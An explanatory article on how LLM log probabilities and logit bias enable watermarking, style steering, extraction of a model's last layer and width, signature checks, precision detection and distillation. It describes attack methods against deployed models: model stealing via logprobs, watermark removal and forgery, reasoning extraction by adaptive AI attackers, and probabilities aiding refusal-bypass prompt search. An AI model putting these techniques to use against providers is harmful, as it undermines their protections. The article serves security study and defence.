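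The method works best where the model has many reasonable choices. If the green tokens together have a probability of 50%, a δ of 2 raises it to 88%. But if a single red token has a probability of 99.9%, the same δ lowers it only to 99.3%. Code, quotations and short factual answers therefore carry a weak signal. A larger δ strengthens the signal but makes the model more likely to choose less suitable words.

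Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) presented in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, avoids this bias on average. It picks each token through a tournament. In the simplest version, the sampler draws two candidates from the model's distribution, and the key and recent text assign each token a random score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. This changes a token's probability from p to

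```
p_new = p × (1 + g − G)
```

where g is the token's score and G is now the total probability of all tokens with a score of 1. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4.

| Score of A | Score of B | New probability of A | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The four cases are equally likely, and A's average probability across them is still 0.6. But in each case the method favours tokens with a score of 1, so a detector with the key will find more of them than expected by chance. The full version runs many rounds with different scores, which strengthens the signal.

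Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, some with the watermark and some without. The share of responses that users rated thumbs up differed by 0.01 percentage points between the two groups, and the share rated thumbs down differed by 0.02, both within the range of chance. This is good evidence that users didn't notice a loss of quality, but the test doesn't show how reliably the detector would find watermarked text after people had edited it.

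Both methods are seriously vulnerable to editing. Because the lists or scores depend on recent text, replacing a word can change the scores of that word and the next few tokens, and a thorough paraphrase can remove most of the signal. Someone who works out which tokens the key favours could also forge the watermark. A negative result is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since it may come from a model without a watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking step.

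Other watermarks identify a copied model rather than its text. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) train an ownership mark into the model's weights and check for it through top-k logprobs. Some changes to sampling instead aim to make models harder to copy.

### Favouring words typical of a style: SWAI

Kirchenbauer's watermark favours a random half of the vocabulary. SWAI uses almost the same arithmetic but favours tokens typical of a chosen style, using a fixed table of token scores. It outperformed DExperts on politeness and reading level. For reading level, An and colleagues took the scores from news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers.

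For each token, they compare its odds of appearing in the wanted kind of text with its odds in the other kinds:

```
s = log(odds in wanted text) − log(odds in other text)
score = s / √(1/n_wanted + 1/n_other)
```

n_wanted and n_other are the token's counts in the two sets of texts, with a small amount added to avoid zeros. Dividing by the square root lowers the scores of rare tokens, whose counts are less reliable. If each set contains a million tokens, a word that appears 300 times in the wanted texts and 100 times in the others scores about 9.4. A word that appears three times in the wanted texts and once in the others has the same ratio but scores only 0.9.

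SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 that score highest, which multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. Unlike an ordinary logit bias, SWAI favours different tokens in different contexts, so it can boost a common word in one sentence and not in another.

Lowering SWAI's boost from 1.5 to 1.0 reduced its reading-level accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B from 85% to 65%, as judged by GPT-4o. Boosts above 1.5 also did worse, probably because they favoured typical words that didn't fit the sentence. When the researchers assigned the scores to random tokens, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points, depending on the level. When they aimed for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The improvement therefore came from the word statistics and not from the boost alone.

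Three human raters also recognised the intended level more often than chance, but less often than GPT-4o did. They identified 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate ones and 73% of the advanced ones.

Instructions in the prompt did much worse, with 37.1% of texts at the intended reading level. The gap was similar for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with 28.9% for prompting and 71.1% for SWAI. But neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so both were unusually bad at following a prompt. The results don't show that SWAI would beat a clear instruction to a current chatbot.

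An and colleagues also argue that SWAI has advantages over activation steering, which adds a direction associated with a trait, such as politeness, to the model's internal activations. They say that activation steering requires choosing suitable layers for each model and can damage fluency or reasoning. However, they did not test activation steering, so their experiments do not show which method controls style better. Activation steering requires the model's weights, while SWAI needs only the model's logits and the ability to change them at every step.

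## How output probabilities revealed part of OpenAI's and Google's models

Log probabilities and logit bias, the two settings that let customers steer a closed model, also let outsiders learn about the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and thirteen colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities combined them to reconstruct the last layer of two OpenAI models. This layer is the matrix W, which turns the network's internal numbers into logits.

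In a post about the paper, Carlini and colleagues write that they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on services like ChatGPT. They built a working version in November and notified every service they knew was vulnerable in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers then published their results.

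The researchers tested the method on five OpenAI models with the company's advance permission, checked the results with OpenAI and deleted the data afterwards. Google's API for PaLM 2 was vulnerable too, but the researchers had no advance permission for Google's models, and all the published measurements come from the OpenAI models.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

The network multiplies W by a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the model's width. The width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

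Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The table shows W and the logits for three prompts, each with a different hidden vector.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1: hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt 2: hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt 3: hidden vector (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
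| E | 1, 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

For instance, E's logit for the first prompt is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

An outsider who sees only the logits can still notice that each logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1 minus the logit for prompt 2. For D, that is 2 × 1 − (−2) = 4. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two lists, because any pair of numbers is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). Only two of the lists are independent, so the model's width is two.

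The general rule is short. If Q is a table of logits with one column per prompt, and H holds the hidden vectors in the same order, then

```
Q = W × H,   so   rank(Q) ≤ d
```

where d is the width, and the rank is the number of independent columns. With more than d varied prompts, the rank is normally equal to d.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent directions and measures how much the logits vary along each. About d of these measurements are large, and the rest are close to zero. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large measurements grew as the researchers added prompts, then stopped growing at about 2,048.

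"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports width estimates that were within one of the true value for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which appeared to have a width of 757 instead of 768 because about a dozen directions in its hidden vectors vary so little that rounding errors hide them.

The same calculation recovers W, except that each recovered column may be a mixture of the real columns. In the example, the first two columns of logits can serve as W, because every other list of logits is a combination of them. Doubling the first column of W and halving the first hidden number would leave all the logits unchanged, so nobody can tell from logits alone which version the model uses.

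### What the researchers recovered

The table shows the results for the five OpenAI models. Ada and babbage were small versions of GPT-3, and OpenAI had never confirmed their widths.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
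| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, to keep the other models' weights secure. Once they accounted for the scrambling, the extracted layers were nearly identical to the real ones.

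The logits also indicated that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, a common way to normalize, or rescale, the hidden vector before the last step. LayerNorm removes one dimension from the hidden vector, so subtracting the average logits from each list should lower the rank by one. The researchers saw this drop for both models.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total, and in the 65-billion-parameter version its share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing this layer. The model's width is probably more useful to a competitor, since it tends to rise with the total number of parameters. The team's main point was that part of a commercial model could be stolen precisely at all, which many researchers, including some of the team, had doubted.

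### Why the attack stops at the last layer

The method works because the final layer, W, is linear, so combining two hidden vectors combines their logits in the same way. This does not hold for earlier layers, which also apply nonlinear functions, and the researchers saw no obvious way to recover a second layer.

Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that much of the information about deeper layers never reaches the logits. In a small artificial model, the hidden vector had 64 numbers, but the inputs varied in only eight independent directions. A weight matrix one layer down had 2,048 degrees of freedom, and 1,792 of them had no effect on any output. No method could recover these from the logits, however many prompts it used. In a real model, the inputs probably vary in many more directions, so the unrecoverable share could be quite different.

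Outsiders might still learn more about the last layer. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits the values it can take. In principle, only one unscrambled version of W would contain only permitted values, but finding it is computationally hard in general. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) looks for similar patterns in logits across sequences of tokens instead of single steps, without using the weights.

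### What Google and OpenAI changed

OpenAI and Google limited customers' use of logprobs and logit bias in the same request. Access to both had made the attack about ten times cheaper, so the limits made it more expensive but not impossible. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the information needed to find the space of possible logits for a model like GPT-3.5 would cost about $500 with logprobs and $16,000 without them.

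A customer described the effect on OpenAI's developer forum in a post titled *Logit_bias does not work now*. Biases still changed which tokens the model chose, but no longer changed the reported logprobs. Logit bias and logprobs remained useful separately, and OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models.

The change inconvenienced some ordinary users. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer wanted to ban certain tokens and sample from the remaining probabilities. Since the change, customers who want to do this have had to delete the banned tokens from the reported list and rescale the other probabilities, which leaves fewer tokens to choose from. Someone replied that OpenAI now listed up to 20 tokens instead of 5, which partly makes up for this.

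Services that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic's, were not vulnerable. To find a model's width, an outsider needs logits for the same set of tokens on every prompt, and the set must contain more tokens than the width. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is far too short for a model with a width in the thousands, and the tokens on the list change from prompt to prompt.

Other defences have their own costs:

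- Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but it would also end word bans and other forms of controlled generation.
- A block list would let customers ban words but not promote them.
- Limits on the number of biased requests per prompt would require the provider to track requests across all accounts, which creates privacy risks.
- A provider could disguise the width by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random numbers. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide in this way, instead of 768.

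Adding noise to the logits could also work as a defense, but if each request gets fresh noise, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the results. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, generate the noise from a secret key and the hidden vector. Repeating a prompt then produces the same noise and reveals nothing new.

They tested several versions on Mistral 7B, assuming the attacker could see all the logits. They measured the loss of quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The last column shows how much probability each method moved between tokens on average.

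| Change to the logits | MMLU score | Width hidden? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | No | 0% |
| Add 2 to a random half | 49.3% | Yes | 34% |
| Add random noise to a random quarter | 55.3% | Yes | 14% |
| Stretch the logits, then add random noise to a quarter | 56.6% | Yes | 50% |

Adding 2 to half the logits, as Kirchenbauer's watermark does, reduced performance by 8.5 percentage points. The best version first multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 and applies a function that leaves large positive logits almost unchanged but pushes negative ones up towards zero. This widens the gaps between the leading tokens, so the noise is less likely to change their order.

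Boyle and colleagues conclude that this version preserves the model's usefulness, which is true for customers who want the most likely answer but not for those who use the probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 4 has about the same effect on the leading tokens as lowering the temperature to 0.25, and in this version the factor varies from prompt to prompt. The researchers measured text quality at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always selects the most likely token. A customer who samples at temperature 1, or steers with a second model's logits, would probably notice a much larger change.

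### The case for leaving the access open

Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and published in the same month, but they preferred to see it as a feature that providers might keep, because it lets customers check what they are paying for.

The space that a model's logits occupy depends on W, so it can identify the model. In one test, an output from a training checkpoint of the open model Pythia 70M fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. An auditor could use the same method to show that a company was selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company hid the model behind a secret prompt. A mismatch would prove little, since slight retraining is enough to change the space. The method could also help customers notice unannounced changes to a model.

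Knowing the space also reduces the number of requests needed to get a full list of logits. In the five-token example, the logits of A and B determine the other three. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the number of requests would fall from 20,000 to 800. That is still far too many for steering, which needs a new list for every token.

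The space also shows which tokens can never be the most likely. In the example, A never has the highest logit by itself. E's logit is higher whenever the second hidden number is positive, D's is higher whenever that number is negative, and all three are equal when it is zero. With this W, greedy decoding would never select A unless it broke ties in A's favour.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried to find the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly 6,000 lists of logits gave a value between 4,600 and 4,650. They considered this an overestimate, because faulty outputs can only raise the apparent width, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many for each token. The guess is weak evidence about the model's size, because about 500 of the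 lists would have to be faulty and OpenAI doesn't always choose powers of two. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" argued that the benefits of access outweighed the harm to providers, since knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model or improve its own. Full logits can make it cheaper to train a copy on a model's outputs, known as distillation, but the paper regarded this as an existing threat. Google and OpenAI still restricted access, which made the paper's proposed checks harder.

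### Logits as a signature

The space alone is a poor signature because anyone who has reconstructed it can invent new logits that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a second pattern that is much harder to imitate. Most models normalize the hidden vector to a fixed length before multiplying it by W, a step the five-token example left out.

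Suppose that the length in the example is always 5. A's logit is the first hidden number and B's is the second, so by Pythagoras's theorem every real output satisfies

```
A² + B² = 25
```

A forger could invent the logits 4, 4, 8, 0 and 12 for tokens A to E. They fit the linear pattern, since C is A + B, D is A − B and E is A + 2B. But the model's possible hidden vectors lie on a circle, which W stretches into an ellipse. The model can't have produced these logits, because 4² + 4² is 32, which isn't the circle's squared radius. In a real model, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with thousands of dimensions.

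The researchers tested this signature on OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' linear patterns, as a forger would. The adjusted outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's ellipse. The method could also distinguish the final version of OLMo 2 from the last checkpoint before it. It needs only one full list of logprobs, and the checker doesn't have to know the prompt.

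To forge the signature, an outsider would first have to work out the ellipse. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the model's width, and the cost of collecting them grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. The estimates below use OpenAI's prices from September 2025.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
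| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger would then have to fit an ellipse to the outputs, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. The researchers estimate that fitting the ellipse for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but they measured fitting times only up to 256 dimensions and warn against relying on the exact figure. The protection is far below the standard of modern cryptography, and a faster algorithm could weaken it.

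One proposal is for providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the answer's logprobs fit the provider's ellipse. A dishonest user might combine real logprobs from several unrelated answers into a fake one. To detect this, the third party could compare the logprobs with a record of everything the model had produced, or check whether the pieces belong together, since logprobs contain a lot of information about the preceding text.

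The proposal also has practical obstacles. The user would need logprobs for far more than 20 tokens at each step, and a provider can erase the signature by altering the outputs slightly. The third party would also need the last layer's parameters, the same part of the model that Carlini's team had extracted. A match would be strong evidence that a model produced an output, but a mismatch would not prove that the provider's model didn't produce it.

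### Numerical precision from 20 logprobs

A short list of logprobs can reveal the number format that a model uses for its logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026).

APIs usually report logprobs as 32-bit numbers, but many models calculate logits in a 16-bit format such as BF16. This format allows only 128 evenly spaced values between 1 and 2, while the 32-bit format allows more than 8 million. Logprobs don't show this spacing because they are the logits minus a constant, but adding the right constant back reveals it.

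In one example, the reported logprobs included −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594, which are all BF16 values, allowing for rounding. The method tries every possible constant for each format, starting with the coarsest, and checks whether all 20 results are permitted values. One constant would be very unlikely to fit all 20 if the logits had a finer format.

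Zhang and colleagues applied this to 100 simple prompts per model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to use 32-bit logits, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts gave the same result. The researchers couldn't check these results against information from the companies. A 16-bit model could look like a 32-bit one if the service applies any 32-bit arithmetic to the logits before softmax. Other parts of the model may also use different formats from the logits.

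The format is a minor secret, but it could help customers notice if a provider switched to cheaper, less precise calculations. A provider can block the method by adding a little random noise to the logprobs. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they considered the method safe to publish partly because the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer exposed logprobs. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models still showed the top 20 logprobs. In its tests, these 20 values also leaked information that users would expect to stay inside the network. Simple classifiers trained on as few as 100 examples recovered some of it better than chance.

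## Which providers expose log probabilities, and whether hiding them prevents copying

Logprobs can reveal a model's number format, and they can also help a competitor train a copy of the model. By late 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting them for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic did not offer them at all. The table shows what several services offer, with a date for each entry because providers often change these settings, sometimes without announcing it.

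| Service and model | Date | Logprobs available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older models that don't reason, such as GPT-4.1 | 2025 | The 20 likeliest tokens |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off | Spring 2026 | The chosen token, and longer lists on some models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None |
| Google, Gemini | 2026 | The 20 likeliest tokens on some models |
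| Anthropic, Claude | 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek's own service, R1 | January 2025 | None |
| Services available through OpenRouter | 2025 | Some, at 23% of endpoints |
| Any open-weight model on the user's own machine | – | All tokens |

The reports on Google's newest models conflict, perhaps because support varies between them.

With an open-weight model, the host's policy matters less, since a customer who needs logprobs can switch hosts or run the model themselves.

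### From 100 logprobs to none

In 2021, OpenAI's API listed the 100 most likely tokens at each position. By early 2024, it listed only five for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI later raised the limit to 20.

The next restriction came with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Commercial services usually hide this working or show only a summary. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, none of the company's reasoning models had offered logprobs, including the first, o1-preview, released in 2024. The customer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how much to trust a model's answers, and lost access to them when switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

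OpenAI's reasoning models also reject logit bias. Microsoft, which sells access to them, says they accept different parameters from other chat models. Customers can still impose a format in some cases. For example, Microsoft's guide shows GPT-5 writing a tool's input according to a grammar the customer supplies.

GPT-5.1 restored some access in November 2025. It let users switch reasoning off, and the API then returned logprobs, although OpenAI had not announced the feature. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.1 returned lists of up to five tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

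These errors look more like faults than a policy. When OpenAI blocks such a request on purpose, its API returns the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor custom values for temperature and top_p, the cut-off for nucleus sampling, so customers can't adjust how random the model's word choice is. The model also has no setting for switching reasoning off. The changelog's entries for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the GPT-6.1 models, which followed in September and October, don't mention logprobs.

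### Stated reasons and likely ones

OpenAI gives no reason in the changelog for leaving logprobs out of GPT-6 Astra, but it has explained why it hides the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), extracted reasoning can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

This also explains why a provider wouldn't report logprobs for the hidden part of an answer. Logprobs are listed with the tokens they cover, so reporting them would reveal the hidden text. The hidden part can be long. In one of Microsoft's examples, GPT-5 used 1,792 of its 2,919 output tokens for reasoning.

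It is unclear why OpenAI withholds logprobs for the visible answer. A forum user guessed that the company had been altering the reported probabilities to hide information about special tokens and then dropped the feature, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The 2024 attacks on its models' last layer and the risk of copying are plausible motives. Visible probabilities also help people search for prompts that defeat a model's refusals.

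Secrecy is unlikely to be the only reason providers hide logprobs. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and showed customers the model's full reasoning, yet its own API returned an error if they asked for R1's logprobs. Anyone could compute those logprobs from the published weights, so DeepSeek probably had a practical reason for withholding them, such as cost or the work of supporting the feature. OpenAI may have had similar reasons. It let GPT-5.4 return 20 logprobs with reasoning switched off, which it probably would not have done if it had been determined to keep them from copiers.

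Anthropic says in a help page for developers that it limits changes to the context around Claude's reasoning to protect against copying through distillation. That restriction concerns reasoning text and doesn't explain the absence of logprobs.

### Why probabilities help a copier

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, distinguishes this authorized use from adversarial distillation, in which a company distills another's model without permission.

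Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized distillation in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained student models on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible answer, which contain more information than its top choice alone.

For example, suppose a teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an untrained student gives each of them one third. Training minimizes the loss

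```
−Σ_i p_i log q_i
```

where p is the target distribution and q is the student's. Each training step pushes the student's logit for token i up or down in proportion to

```
p_i − q_i
```

If the teacher's probabilities are available, they serve as p. If only its text is available, p is 1 for the token the teacher generated and 0 for all others.

| What the student sees | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
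|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| The teacher wrote A | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The teacher wrote B | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| The teacher wrote C | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

In the 30% of cases where the teacher writes B, the student lowers A, the token it most needs to raise. These errors cancel out over many samples, because the pushes from text, weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, average to exactly those in the first row. A student trained on text therefore moves toward the same distribution as one trained on probabilities, but it needs more data. Estimating B's probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 230 samples at the same position, or a single list of logprobs.

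Log probabilities have less of an advantage over sampled text when the teacher model gives one token nearly all the probability. At 99%, for example, a single sample contains almost as much information as the full list of probabilities. Much of a computer program or a calculation consists of such tokens.

Text also has an advantage over logprobs, because a student model can learn from it even if the student and teacher have different vocabularies. To learn directly from the teacher's logprobs, the student needs the same tokens as the teacher or a conversion method such as the byte-level one by Hayase and colleagues.

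### How much computation probabilities can save

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared training on a teacher's text with a method that uses the teacher's probabilities, in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The method works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a score, which is the teacher's log probability minus the student's.
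4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.01, the score is −3.9, which marks the token as a probable mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole answer, so finding the wrong step takes trial and error.

Thinking Machines used Qwen3 8B as the student and Qwen3 32B as the teacher. Training the untuned student on about 400,000 written answers brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million answers. On-policy distillation raised the student from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

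That took about one-ninth of the computation needed to continue training on text that somebody had already generated, or about one-thirtieth if the computation used to generate the text is included. Thinking Machines also cited tests by the Qwen team in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on the same competition with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours.

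These figures don't isolate the value of logprobs. The student trained with logprobs also learned from its own mistakes, whereas the one trained on text saw only the teacher's answers. The method that used less compute also started from a model that had already reached 60% by training on text alone.

The method also requires the teacher to score text written by the student, which few closed services allow. An API that reports logprobs only for its own answers isn't enough, so restoring the top 20 logprobs would not by itself give a copier these savings.

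### Whether text alone is enough

Researchers disagree about whether closed models can be distilled effectively without logits. Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher, thinks distillation without logits is too inefficient to matter. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, think training on text and reasoning traces works.

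A public experiment by DeepSeek supports Greenblatt and Lambert. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without using R1's logits. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and so had its full reasoning, which customers of a closed service usually don't get.

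The cost of the text is also unlikely to stop a large company from copying a model. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so 2 million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000. Even if logprobs cut this cost by a factor of 30, the savings would be small for a company that trains large models.

The largest documented copying campaigns did not use logprobs either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

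| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewritten replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

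Some of this use goes beyond training a student to imitate a teacher token by token. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also says that copiers may use a model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. Grades and tasks are useful as plain text, so hiding logprobs doesn't prevent these uses. OpenAI's new usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, ban customers from using its models to grade answers, create tasks or select data for a competing model.

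The campaigns show that three companies thought the text was worth the effort, but not how much it improved their models. Anthropic asserts that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it can't see how the companies trained their models. It also has a stake in the question, because it competes with them and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

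The sizes of the campaigns differ greatly too. MiniMax's campaign was about 16 times as large as the set of examples that DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1, while DeepSeek's campaign was less than a fifth the size of that set. A small set could still help if a company chose it carefully, so the number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of the benefit.

The legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. There is clearer evidence that withholding logprobs makes copying less efficient, but that a well-funded company can make up the difference with more text.

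### Hiding the reasoning instead

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest defences focus on reasoning text. Both companies have tested how much worse a student model performs when trained on summaries of another model's reasoning instead of the full text.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of a distillation experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes the experiment. A model of GPT-6 Astra's class worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on summaries of the first model's reasoning and the other on the full reasoning, then gave both some reinforcement learning. It evaluated both students on two cybersecurity tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

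Anthropic ran a similar test with the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company measured the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
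| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8 | 80.4 |

Students trained on full reasoning scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher on all three tests than those trained on summaries. The OpenAI scores come from the setting with the highest token limit, about 520,000. With a limit of about 16,000, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full reasoning. The latter may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens.

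Reinforcement learning made up for much of what the summaries left out. Before this training, the student trained on full reasoning scored almost nine times as high on SEC-bench Pro as the student trained on summaries, but afterwards it scored only a quarter higher. On ExploitBench, reinforcement learning raised the student trained on summaries well above the other student's starting score, though the gap between them widened from 6.4 to 9.8 points. A copier with suitable tasks and enough computing power can therefore recover part of the loss, but hiding the reasoning still makes the copy worse or more expensive.

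These tests suggest that a provider with limited resources should protect the reasoning first, because a student model can learn steps from it that never appear in the answer. None of the tests measured the effect of hiding logprobs.

Both companies report that their defences now work much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that distillers harvested about 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. OpenAI tested its defences with AI attackers that adapted to the model's replies. Their average success rate in extracting reasoning from earlier questions fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For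 the question the model was answering at the time, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

The companies measured these results themselves. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so its figure leaves out any campaign it missed. OpenAI's comparison involved different models as well as different defences, so it is hard to tell how much the defences contributed.

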